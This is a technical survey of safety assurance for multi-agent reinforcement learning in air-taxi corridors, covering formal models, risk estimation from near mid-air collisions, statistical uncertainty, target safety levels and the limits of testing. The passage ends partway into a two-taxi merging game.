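# Safety assurance of multi-agent reinforcement learning: predictability, verification and runtime protection

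## Learned multi-agent policies and what a safety case must show

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn, by trial and reward, to act in a shared environment. An agent may be an aircraft, a robot or a car. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it observes into an action, and the policies of all the agents form the joint policy. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, produces these rules by adjusting the networks over many thousands of simulated runs to increase reward. Safety assurance is a much older discipline, which involves showing someone who can refuse approval that a system's risk is low enough for a stated use.

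Plans for air taxis and delivery drones over cities have brought learned multi-agent policies and safety cases together. *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors* (Aloor and Balakrishnan, 2026) describes a long-term vision in which these aircraft would fly in corridors, lanes of airspace set aside for them. Authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would provide no air traffic control inside the corridors, so the aircraft would have to keep themselves apart.

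### Two routes into one corridor

Air taxis arrive on two routes that meet at a merge point and continue as a single corridor. They all fly at the same altitude and may not leave their routes, so at each decision a taxi can only speed up, hold its speed or slow down. In *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020) gave simulated airliners these three choices every 12 seconds. In *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM* (urban air mobility), Chen, Evans and colleagues (2023) applied the scheme to air taxis on a small network with such a merge.

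Each of their taxis observes its own speed, heading and distance to its destination. It observes the same things for other taxis within 1,500 m, along with how far away they are. The rewards are all penalties. A taxi loses one point when another comes within 150 m, which Chen and colleagues count as a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Between 150 and 500 m, the penalty shrinks as the distance grows. There is a small fixed penalty for every step in the air, because otherwise all the taxis might fly at minimum speed, and a small penalty for every change of speed. A taxi that exceeds its maximum flying time loses one point and leaves the simulation.

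### The formal model

The usual model for such a problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Each agent chooses for itself, none sees the whole situation, and what happens next depends only on the present state and the actions taken in it. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, builds the model from nine parts:

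| Symbol | Meaning | At the merge |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbb{I}$ | the agents, $n$ in number | the taxis on both routes |
| $\mathbb{S}$ | the possible states, with $b_0$ the probabilities of the starting states | position, speed and heading of every taxi |
| $\mathbb{A}_i$ | the actions open to agent $i$; one from each agent makes a joint action $\mathbf{a}$ | slow down, hold, speed up |
| $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$ | the probability that state $s'$ follows state $s$ under joint action $\mathbf{a}$ | how the taxis move, wind included |
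| $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ | the reward for one step | the penalties for closeness, time and speed changes |
| $\mathbb{O}_i$ | the observations agent $i$ can receive | its own data and those of taxis within 1,500 m |
| $O(\mathbf{a},s',\mathbf{o})$ | the probability of the joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ on reaching $s'$ | errors in sensors and position broadcasts |
| $\mathcal{H}$ | the number of steps | the length of the traffic period |
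| $\gamma$ | the discount factor, from 0 to 1, which sets the weight of later rewards | 0.99 for Brittain and colleagues |

A policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ after the history $h_i$ of its own observations and actions. The joint policy is the product of these:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{h})=\prod_{i\in\mathbb{I}}\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$$

The product means that the taxis choose independently once their histories are fixed. No taxi can make its choice wait on what another is choosing at the same moment. Training looks for a joint policy with a high value, which is the expected sum of discounted rewards from the start:

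$$V^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\mathcal{H}-1}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\,\middle|\,b_0,\pi\right]$$

Nobody computes the best joint policy for a real corridor. Ten taxis with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions at a single step, and Amato notes that the worst-case computation needed to solve a Dec-POMDP exactly grows roughly doubly exponentially. Learning algorithms instead estimate values from sampled runs. Many also simplify the policy. For instance, the network of Brittain and colleagues uses only the current observation. Amato warns that such "reactive" policies can be arbitrarily worse than ones that use the history.

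The Dec-POMDP is popular but fits air traffic imperfectly, because it assumes that all agents share one reward. Where rewards differ, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) places the problem in a wider class, the partially observable stochastic game. Brittain and colleagues give every aircraft the same reward function but penalise only the two in conflict, so aircraft can receive different rewards. This difference may be harmless when one operator runs all the air taxis, but two competing companies whose aircraft merge at the same point are harder to model as a team.

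### Training together, flying separately

The most common way to train such policies is centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). During training, the algorithm can use any information in the simulator, including the true state and the policies of all the agents. In flight, each taxi has only its own observations. CTDE addresses the instability that arises when agents learn separately and each agent's policy changes alter the environment for the others.

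Brittain and colleagues put a copy of one network in every aircraft. The network outputs a probability for each of the three actions and an estimate of the reward still to come. Thirty simulated traffic periods run in parallel, and the aircraft sample their actions from the probabilities. The algorithm then compares the reward that followed each action with the network's estimate. It makes better-than-expected actions more likely and worse ones less likely, within a cap on how far one update may shift the policy. The updated network is copied to all the aircraft and the cycle repeats, for 100,000 periods in their experiments.

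Training in simulation therefore produces policies that are fitted to one another. Each has adapted to partners that behave like copies of itself, at the traffic densities used in training. The policy itself does not check in flight whether either condition still holds.

### Why a high reward does not bound the worst case

The value $V^{\pi}$ is an average over all possible outcomes, so a joint policy can raise it and still leave a small chance of disaster if gains elsewhere outweigh that risk. The reward weights determine how large those gains must be. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sharifi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained delivery drones with the same three speed actions, using a penalty of 1 for an NMAC and 0.0001 for each three-second step in the air. On those two terms alone, and ignoring discounting, cutting a minute from a flight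 is worth as much as avoiding a 1-in-500 chance of an NMAC on it. The paper lists these weights as training settings, not as a judgement of acceptable risk. A heavier NMAC penalty would increase the time saving needed to offset a given risk, but the reward would still trade one against the other.

Penalties can also produce unwanted behavior. Chen and colleagues warn that when traffic is too dense for the algorithm to find a good solution, training may result in a policy that holds every taxi in the air, or even one that causes collisions, because a taxi that collides incurs no further penalties.

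Average test scores can also hide rare failures. In one of the three airspaces that Brittain and colleagues tested, an average of 29.99 out of 30 aircraft crossed without losing separation over 200 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.141. These figures are consistent with 199 perfect runs and one in which two aircraft came too close. The average is nearly perfect as a measure of learning, but a safety assessor would want to know what happened in any run where aircraft lost separation.

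Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, write the safety requirement separately from the reward. The agents maximise expected reward subject to

$$\mathrm{dist}\big(s^{(i)}(t),s^{(j)}(t)\big)\ge r_{\text{safety}}\quad\text{for all } i\ne j \text{ and all } t\ge 0,$$

where $s^{(i)}(t)$ is the state of agent $i$ at time $t$ and $r_{\text{safety}}$ the smallest permitted distance. No gain in speed can buy a breach of this condition. Writing it down does not make a trained network obey it, though, and Choi and colleagues report that the usual methods for training under constraints are often unstable in practice. Aloor and Balakrishnan keep separation inside the reward and accept that some other mechanism must step in when two aircraft come too close.

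### What assurance asks for

In Order 8040.4C, the FAA (2023) defines safety as the state in which the risk of harm is acceptable. The risk need not be zero, but under the order someone must state how large it is, and a named official must sign to accept it before a planned change can go ahead.

Assessment starts with hazards, which are conditions or objects that could cause or contribute to an accident or incident. A hazard's risk combines the severity and likelihood of its effect. At the merge, hazards include a late position broadcast, a stretch of traffic denser than any in training, and a taxi from another operator that does not yield as expected. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts an established method of hazard analysis to reinforcement learning. Analysts identify scenarios that lead to a loss, change the training to counter them, and repeat the analysis with the new policy until the remaining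 risk meets the objectives. The paper demonstrates the method on a single drone learning to navigate and land, so it does not show how the method handles hazards that arise between agents.

The assessor also needs something to measure, and collisions are too rare to count. The FAA allows precursors such as separation losses to serve as a basis for predicting accidents. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) distinguishes a conflict (a predicted breach of the minimum separation), a loss of separation (an actual breach) and a near mid-air collision (NMAC), the most severe of the three. However, *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), from CANSO, the association of air traffic control providers, argues that counts of broken separation rules are becoming a poorer guide to whether anyone is keeping the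 risk acceptable.

A safety case must then compare the measured risk with a target level of safety. Campos and Marques (2016), in *On a dimensionless alternative to the ICAO target level of safety*, cite the International Civil Aviation Organization's target of fewer than 5 × 10⁻⁹ collisions per flight hour, or one in 200 million hours. For air taxis, Chen and colleagues use a target of 0.94 collisions per 100,000 flight hours, taken from US general aviation, which allows almost 1,900 times as many collisions per hour. Because targets differ this much, a statement that a learned policy "meets the target level of safety" means little unless it specifies the target.

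It also means little without operating limits, the conditions under which the claim holds. Chen and colleagues limit traffic density. They divide time at the merge into 200-second windows and give each a capacity of seven aircraft for the learned policy. A taxi that would arrive in a full window waits on the ground. Operating limits could also cover wind, sensor quality and the mix of operators.

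A safety case must connect test results, proofs and monitoring records to a claim about safety. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), on automated road vehicles, defines the general form, an assurance case, as an "auditable artifact that provides a convincing and sound argument for a claim" from evidence, in a given context. For the merge, the claim might be that collisions stay below the chosen target. The context includes the operating limits. The argument must still hold after approval. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), the system must keep checking its requirements in operation and log any violation that would invalidate the case.

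Templates for such arguments exist. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (2025) builds on AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which sets out how to gather evidence about a machine-learned component at each stage of its development. Safety cases for systems of several learned agents are less developed. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a review of research on cooperating vehicles, found no auditable safety case that follows a multi-agent scenario from shared data to the vehicles' actions. It treats success in simulation as evidence of technical capability, but not as sufficient for certification.

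### Why a collision belongs to the joint policy

A component-by-component argument runs into trouble at the merge because avoiding a collision means keeping a distance from other agents, and checking that requires the agents' joint state. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, call such safety properties global and distinguish them from local ones, such as staying below a speed limit, which can be checked from a single agent's state.

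Suppose two taxis are each 1,500 m short of the merge, flying at 50 m/s, and each can instantly speed up or slow down by 5 m/s. If one speeds up and the other slows down, the first reaches the merge after 27 seconds, with the second still about 270 m short of it. If both slow down, they arrive together after 33 seconds. So the rule "when level with another taxi, slow down" works every time against a taxi that speeds up, but two taxis that both follow it collide. Real policies decide again every few seconds and may break the tie by chance or through a small difference in speed, but the safety of one taxi's policy still depends on the other taxi's policy. Sharifi and colleagues found that their learned policy interacted more safely with a fleet that followed fixed rules than with one that followed a second learned policy.

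Checking every pair of taxis is not enough either. With three taxis, the middle one may have to slow down for the taxi ahead and speed up for the taxi behind. It can resolve either conflict alone but not both at once. Researchers call a region of states where this happens a "leaky corner". Choi and colleagues say that finding these regions without redoing the whole analysis for all the agents at once is an open problem.

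### Three kinds of evidence

Three kinds of evidence can support a claim about the joint policy. The most modest is predictable behaviour. If the taxis settle on a convention, such as letting the one nearer the merge go first, and keep to it as conditions change, then the risk measured in tests should be a fair forecast for untested flights. Formal verification is meant to prove that a mathematical model of the taxis and their networks never reaches a collision from a stated set of starting states, but the proof does not show that the real taxis behave like the model. In runtime assurance, a monitor watches the traffic and a safety filter replaces dangerous actions, so the taxis stay separated whatever the network outputs, as long as the sensors work and the taxi still has room to manoeuvre. Garg and colleagues credit these methods with guarantees in both theory and practice, and plain MARL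 with neither, but the filters need a known model of how the agents move. A third taxi is also a problem for the filters because, as Choi and colleagues point out, the control methods behind them generally give rigorous guarantees for only one safety constraint at a time.

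## Measuring the risk level and how much it varies

Someone has to measure how risky the merge is before an assessor can judge whether a proof or a safety filter makes it safe enough. Aviation engineers choose an event that is common enough to count, record how often it occurs in simulated traffic, convert that count into expected collisions, and compare the result with the target level of safety. Chen and colleagues carried out all four steps for a learned policy, and the published version of their study gives enough figures to examine each one.

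### Counting near misses

The event usually counted is the near mid-air collision (NMAC), which Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, define as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. A simulator can detect this from the aircraft's positions, without modelling their shapes. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) traces these dimensions to a 1969 FAA study group, which used the distances pilots reported for about 4,500 near misses in 1968. The paper also questions whether the dimensions suit drones with a wingspan of a metre or less. Chen and colleagues round the horizontal distance to 150 m. They also count a milder event, the loss of well clear, in which two air taxis come within 500 m of each other.

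They simulated their test traffic in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator. A third route crosses the corridor beyond the merge. Departures on each route average 30 seconds apart at high demand, 60 at medium and 120 at low. Each run has 30 flights, and they ran every setting 30 times with different random schedules and averaged the results (Monte Carlo simulation). A separate set of 200 runs without a controller logged 1,000 flight hours. This works out to five hours per run and ten minutes per flight, so 30 runs give about 150 flight hours.

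### From near misses to collisions

Chen and colleagues estimate the number of collisions from the number of NMACs:

$$\text{expected collisions} = N_{\text{NMAC}} \times 0.005038 \times 0.005$$

The factor 0.005038 is the probability that an NMAC is also a collision, which Chen and colleagues define as two taxis within 10 m of each other. They measured it in the 1,000 hours without a controller. The factor 0.005 accounts for a backup missing from the simulation, the onboard system ACAS X, which warns of an imminent collision and recommends a manoeuvre. Chen and colleagues took this value from Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022). *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* reports simulated encounters between two aircraft, in which the probability of an NMAC was 3.01 × 10⁻³ without the system and 1.50 × 10⁻⁵ when the aircraft followed its vertical and speed advice,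 which is 200 times lower. With both factors applied, about 40,000 simulated NMACs correspond to one expected collision.

The same counts also give a risk ratio. Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden (2024), in *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*, define it as

$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{P(\text{NMAC})_{\text{with the controller}}}{P(\text{NMAC})_{\text{without it}}}$$

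A value of 0 means the controller prevented every NMAC, and a value above 1 means it caused more than it prevented. Chen and colleagues invert this ratio in their text, defining it as the risk without intervention divided by the risk with it. Their results follow the usual definition, so a reader who relied on the text would mistake their worst controller for their best.

Both conversion factors appear in the numerator and denominator of the risk ratio, so they cancel if they are the same with and without the controller. Uncertainty about their values then does not affect the ratio. However, the ratio does not show whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

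### What the learned policy achieved

The table gives estimated collisions per 100,000 flight hours at high demand. The target is 0.94. Ground delays keep the number of taxis per 200-second window within the stated limit. The rule-based controller slows a taxi when the one ahead is too close and speeds it up when the gap is large.

| Taxis allowed per window | Learned policy | Rule-based controller | No controller |
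|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 75.51 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 10.30 | 84.32 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 43.06 | 61.52 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 115.34 | 122.14 |
| 8 | 3.70 | 242.24 | 112.65 |
| 9 | 23.88 | 370.52 | 145.36 |
| 10 | 23.49 | 623.08 | 163.31 |
| 11 | 32.39 | 673.24 | 155.52 |

The learned policy meets the risk target at up to seven taxis per window, the rule-based controller at up to four, and uncontrolled traffic only at one. Chen and colleagues trained the policy at a limit of ten, where its estimated risk is 25 times the target. The training density is therefore a poor guide to how much traffic a policy can handle safely.

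Without the traffic limit, risk depended heavily on demand:

| Demand | No controller | Rule-based controller (risk ratio) | Learned policy (risk ratio) | Losses of well clear per flight hour, learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 205.53 | 908.25 (4.42) | 195.51 (0.95) | 792.4 |
| Medium | 137.62 | 559.46 (4.07) | 17.53 (0.13) | 232.5 |
| Low | 76.19 | 193.73 (2.54) | 30.85 (0.40) | 127.8 |

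At high demand, the rule-based controller more than quadrupled the risk, apparently because taxis slowed to their minimum speed and had no way left to avoid each other. The learned policy reduced the risk by only 5% at high demand, compared with 87% at medium demand and 60% in light traffic, which left light traffic riskier than medium.

These comparisons depend on which event is counted. From medium to low demand, losses of well clear under the learned policy fell by almost half, while estimated collisions rose by three quarters. At high demand, the policy produced 70% more losses of well clear than no controller, but slightly fewer NMACs. Chen and colleagues did not try to minimise losses of well clear, but an assessor who counted only those would have ranked the conditions differently.

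With the limit of seven in place, the estimates were 0.66, 0.65 and 0.51 at high, medium and low demand. This stability is the study's best evidence that the system's risk is predictable. Having fewer taxis in the air does not fully explain it. At low demand, an average of five taxis per 200 seconds would reach the busier of the two junctions even without a limit, yet the estimated risk there was 60 times higher without the limit than with it. Bunched departures are one possible reason for the difference.

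### How much of this is noise

The learned policy's risk falls from 0.90 to 0.66 as the limit rises from five taxis to seven. More traffic should not make the merge safer, and in the published version Chen and colleagues attribute such departures from the trend to Monte Carlo variability. They report averages without confidence intervals, but their figures allow a rough check of this explanation.

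By the formula, 0.66 collisions per 100,000 hours corresponds to 0.26 NMACs per flight hour, or about 39 in 150 hours. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. If NMACs occurred independently, the interval for a count of 39 would run from 28 to 53, or 0.47 to 0.90 collisions per 100,000 hours. At a limit of five, where the estimate is 0.90, the interval would run from 0.68 to 1.18. Chance could therefore explain the whole dip, and the data are not enough to show that the policy meets the target at a limit of five.

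The true intervals are probably wider, because the NMACs do not look independent. At high demand without a controller, Chen and colleagues report 467 losses of well clear per flight hour, or 78 in a ten-minute flight, in a run with only 29 other taxis. They do not state when one event ends and the next begins, but the rate is so high that they seem to have counted each time step as a separate event. Two taxis flying close together for a minute would then count as many events.

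The column with no controller supports the same conclusion. Its risk goes from 84.32 to 61.52 to 122.14 as the limit rises from five taxis to seven. Its values for two to eleven taxis typically scatter by about 15 collisions per 100,000 hours around a fitted straight line, more than ten times the scatter that independent NMACs would produce. A controller that separates taxis quickly should shorten encounters and reduce the scatter, but averages alone don't show by how much.

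The simplest remedy is to resample whole runs rather than individual NMACs. An analyst draws 30 runs at random from the 30 available, allowing repeats, computes the average, and does this many thousands of times. The middle 95% of those averages is a bootstrap confidence interval. Because runs are resampled whole, the interval accounts for events that cluster within a run. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50,000 such resamples.

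Some of the results hold even under pessimistic assumptions about the noise. Of the eleven limits tested, the four highest have the four highest risks under the learned policy, which would happen once in 330 times if the limit made no difference. Risk therefore rises with density, although it may not first pass the target at eight taxis. The evidence that light traffic is riskier than medium traffic is weaker, because it rests on two averages that differ by a factor of 1.8. Both averages are still far above the target, so an assessor could not rely on light demand alone to make the merge safe.

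Other work gives more of the information needed. Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden tested learned policies for air taxis over New York on 100 randomly chosen three-hour windows of traffic, and plotted risk ratios with their standard deviations for fleets of 100 to 500 aircraft. The standard deviation shows how much results differ between windows. It does not show how well the tests have pinned down the average, a distinction that *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) sets out with the usual formula:

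$$95\%\ \text{interval}\approx\mu\pm1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $n$ is the number of independent runs. When $n = 100$, the uncertainty in the average is $\sigma/10$. An operator needs $\sigma$ to plan for an afternoon with unusually high risk, while an authority needs the interval for the average to compare a long-run rate with a target.

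### Training the policy again

Chen and colleagues tested the best model from training at a limit of ten. Their 30 runs sample the traffic that this joint policy might meet, but they don't show what a second training would have produced. Training depends on a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. The seed affects the initial network weights, the order of the traffic and the actions that the agents try, so two trainings that differ only in their seed can produce policies with different risk levels.

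*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) separates training noise from testing noise for agents built on language models by comparing three nearly identical training runs and testing one of the resulting models twice. Scores differed between runs by 1.5 points on a benchmark of 500 tasks and by 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks of 50 to 127 tasks. The paper attributes most of the variation to testing. However, all three runs started from the same capable model, so they had less room to diverge than networks that start from random weights.

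In a multi-agent system the seed can matter more, because agents may settle on different conventions. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained a simulated government to set taxes for an economy of 100 households. Outcomes varied widely between seeds, and Sharma suggests this was because each run converged on one of a few distinct fiscal regimes. Air taxis could likewise learn to let the nearer taxi go first under one seed and the faster taxi under another, in which case an average over seeds would describe neither system.

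Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how confidence intervals shrink as training runs with different seeds are added in *CRAX*, a benchmark for single agents that learn under safety constraints. The intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and they settled on ten. Simple statistics predict this pattern. For normally distributed results, the 95% interval extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average with three seeds, 1.2 with five, 0.7 with ten and 0.5 with twenty. These widths allow for the uncertainty in estimating the standard deviation from few seeds. The formula that uses 1.96 standard errors ignores this uncertainty, which makes its interval about 30% too narrow at five seeds.

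Multi-agent studies still commonly train each method with five random seeds. *MAGIC* (2026), which proposes a multi-agent training method, reports its main results over five seeds with standard deviations or shaded bands, which is better than reporting averages alone. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), earlier work on a set of Atari games found that when researchers compare averages from five runs per game, a change with no real effect looks like an improvement more than half the time. The Atari work also proposed the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of runs before averaging. This is reasonable for deciding which algorithm usually learns better, but in a safety assessment it would discard the runs that produced a dangerous policy.

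An assessor can ask more directly how likely the next training run is to produce an acceptable policy. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* calculates a 95% interval for this probability for single agents that learn a task in phases. When all 50 of its seeds succeeded, the interval for a new seed's chance of success ran from 92.9% to 100%, so even 50 successes out of 50 cannot rule out a failure rate of one in 14. With five successes out of five, the same method gives a lower bound of 57%.

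If the authority approves one fixed set of networks, the assessor needs test results for those networks and can ignore variation between training seeds. That variation becomes important when the operator retrains for a new route, or when a company cites published results as evidence about a policy it trained itself.

### Fair comparisons and bad days

Noise is easier to control in a comparison than in an absolute estimate. If two controllers fly the same schedules in the same wind, a difficult schedule raises the risk of both, and the difference between them is more stable than either number. Sharma gives the gain for $n$ pairs with outcomes $Y_1$ and $Y_0$:

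$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{paired})=\operatorname{Var}(\text{independent})-\frac{2}{n}\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1,Y_0)$$

In the simulated economy, outcomes under two policies with the same seed mostly had a correlation above 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, and with equal spread on both sides, one paired run using the same seed for both policies gives about as much precision as ten independent ones. Adding a universal basic income changed Sharma's measure of wealth inequality by −0.039. The paired interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027. The independent interval ran from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero and would have left the direction of the effect in doubt. Pairing helps only when the outcomes rise and fall together, and it makes the estimate less precise if they move in opposite directions. At the merge, pairing would suit comparing limits of seven and eight taxis, or comparing a policy with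 and without a safety filter.

An average can also conceal how the risk is distributed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends adding a measure of the tail for safety-critical tasks, such as the conditional value at risk:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\rho}(L)=\mathbb{E}\left[L\mid L\ge q_{\rho}(L)\right]$$

$L$ is the loss in one run, such as its number of NMACs, and $q_\rho(L)$ is the level that a fraction $\rho$ of runs stay below. With $\rho = 0.9$, CVaR is the average loss over the worst tenth of runs. For example, two policies could each have 39 NMACs in 30 runs, the first with one or two in every run and the second with all 39 in a single run. Their averages over all runs are the same, but the worst three runs average 2 NMACs for the first policy and 13 for the second. Thirty runs are too few to estimate CVaR well, because the estimate uses only three of them.

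### What the estimate rests on

More runs would narrow the interval around 0.66 but not correct an error in the conversion. The learned policy alone has one NMAC every 3.8 flight hours, or about one every 23 flights, if each counted event is a separate encounter. The system meets its target because the formula assumes that a backup, absent from these runs, would prevent 199 of every 200 NMACs. The table shows how the estimate at seven taxis per window changes under other assumptions.

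| Assumption | Collisions per 100,000 hours | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.66 | 0.7 |
| An NMAC is a collision with probability 0.025 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| The backup just meets the international limit of 0.04 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| The backup is ten times weaker than published | 6.6 | 7 |
| Pilots ignore the backup's advice 10% of the time | 14.5 to 20.9 | 15 to 22 |
| The backup can only change speed | 58 | 62 |

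The probability of 0.025 comes from *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023), which cites it for encounters between two conventional aircraft. The paper also cites 0.0006 to 0.001 for encounters between a drone and a conventional aircraft, which would lower the estimate. Katz, Moss and colleagues say only that the probability is below 0.1. These figures refer to whole encounters, so the substitution is rough if Chen and colleagues did count time steps.

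The backup's original risk ratio of 0.005 comes from a study by Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, who also cite the International Civil Aviation Organization's limit of 0.04 for encounters in which both aircraft carry such a system. When they allowed for a 10% chance that the pilot does not respond to any advice, the backup's ratio rose to between 0.11 and 0.16. An automated taxi would presumably respond every time. But the backup can reach 0.005 only if a taxi is free to climb or descend, and the taxis at the merge are not allowed to leave their routes. With speed changes alone, the ratio in the study is 0.44. Speed changes need a long lead time, and they cannot resolve a head-on encounter at the same altitude.

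All these ratios are for encounters between two aircraft, but the merge brings together several. Roux, Perotto and Picard (2025), in *Towards Scalable Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspaces with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simplified version of ACAS-Xu, the variant for uncrewed aircraft. They placed two to eight aircraft around a circle, pointed them at its centre and ran 50,000 simulations for each case. There were no NMACs with two aircraft, but with more, NMACs occurred under all six methods they tried for combining advice about several intruders. The method they identify as the official one adds up the costs for each intruder, and with more than three aircraft it did worse than choosing turns at random. This shows that a backup factor measured with two aircraft may not hold in dense traffic, where air taxis need it most. The result does not give a backup factor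 for air taxis, because sending every aircraft to one point is a severe test and the aircraft could only turn.

### What the target rests on

Chen and colleagues describe 0.94 as a target for mid-air collisions in general aviation, which covers most private flying. The source they cite reports on a government goal, which the US Department of Transportation (DOT, 2023) gives as no more than 0.94 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours. That goal covers all fatal accidents, including those caused by engine failure, bad weather and pilot error as well as collisions. DOT later lowered it to 0.92 for 2025.

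Mid-air collisions are a small part of that total. Katz, Moss and colleagues put them at about one in every 4 million flight hours for US general aviation, or 0.025 per 100,000. The learned policy's estimate of 0.66 is about 26 times that rate. It also nearly equals the rate of all fatal accidents in general aviation, which the FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) estimates at 0.68 for 2024. Air taxis that met the target exactly would have more collisions per hour than general aviation has fatal accidents from all causes. Katz, Moss and colleagues put the rate for passenger jets at one collision in about 650 million hours.

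The error affects any traffic limit that an authority could approve from these results, but not the comparison between controllers, since the learned policy has less than a hundredth of the rule-based controller's estimated risk at seven taxis per window. An assessor would have to choose a target for collisions alone and then find the traffic limit again. With a target of 0.025, the only limits in the results table that qualify are three taxis or fewer, where the 30 runs produced no estimated collisions. Those zeros are weak evidence, because a true rate of 0.025 would have produced only one or two NMACs in 150 hours.

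### Showing the target by testing alone

Flying the taxis and counting actual collisions would avoid the conversion altogether. If collisions occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per flight hour, the probability of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the target, $T$ must be long enough that a system exactly at the target would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

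$$e^{-\lambda T}\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad T\ge\frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda}=\frac{2.996}{0.94\times10^{-5}}\approx 319{,}000\ \text{hours}$$

One air taxi would have to fly continuously for 36 years without a collision to provide enough evidence. A fleet of 100, each flying 2,000 hours a year, would need about 19 months. Passengers or people on the ground would be exposed to an unproven system during that time. A single collision would raise the requirement to about 505,000 flight hours. Showing that the taxis meet a target of one collision in 4 million hours would require 12 million hours without a collision, and the international target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ collisions per hour would require about 600 million.

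In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in London, published the classic arguments that testing cannot show that life-critical software meets requirements as strict as one failure in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence a failure-free record justifies. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees $t$ hours without failure, should give the system a probability of $t/(t+s)$ of surviving another $s$ hours. This probability is one half when $s=t$, so 1,000 hours without failure justify only 50% confidence that the next 1,000 will also be failure-free, and any stronger claim needs another kind of evidence.

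Butler and Finelli also examined an apparent solution, which is to combine several components and multiply their failure probabilities. Two components that each fail once in 10,000 hours would seem to fail together only once in 100 million hours. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and testing for independence at that level takes as long as testing the whole system. The formula for the merge multiplies probabilities in this way. If a faulty position broadcast misleads the learned policy and the backup at once, the two will fail together far more often than multiplying their failure probabilities would indicate.

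Simulation removes the shortage of hours. At five flight hours per run, 319,000 hours is about 64,000 runs. Chen and colleagues trained their policy on 150,000 runs in roughly four hours, so at the same speed they could have run the whole test in under two hours and counted collisions directly, at least for the system without its backup. Where events are rarer still, Katz, Moss and colleagues describe importance sampling. The simulator draws encounters $x_i$ from a distribution $q$ that favours dangerous ones, and then weights each NMAC by how likely that encounter is under the realistic distribution $p$:

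$$\hat P(\text{NMAC})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{NMAC in }x_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

This can replace billions of ordinary simulations when the probability is around 10⁻⁹, although a good $q$ is hard to choose.

Both methods give the collision rate in simulation, so their accuracy depends on how closely $p$ matches real traffic. For conventional aircraft, engineers built $p$ from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the United States. No such record exists for air taxis, and Katz, Moss and colleagues note that models for new types of aircraft must draw on expert judgement. Engineers can then use flight tests to correct the simulator. The team developing ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to update its models. It did not use them to measure a collision rate, which would have required far more encounters.

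## Finding out why the risk varies

The learned policy at the merge had an estimated risk of less than one collision per 100,000 flight hours in some traffic and almost 200 in other traffic. To lower the second figure, an operator needs to know its cause, because the remedy depends on it. For example, retraining on denser traffic does not help if two fleets follow different conventions for giving way. They need a shared rule, but that would not help if one taxi cannot detect the other.

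### The merging game

Chen and colleagues reduce the merge to a single decision by two taxis that would otherwise arrive together. Holding speed never resolves the conflict, so the choice that matters is between speeding up and slowing down. Each cell gives the cost to taxi 1 and then to taxi 2:

| | Taxi 2 speeds up | Taxi 2 slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi 1 speeds up | 1, 1 | 0, 0.01 |
| Taxi 1 slows down | 0.01, 0 | 1, 1 |

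The cost of 1 stands for an unresolved conflict and the 0.01 for the energy lost by slowing down.

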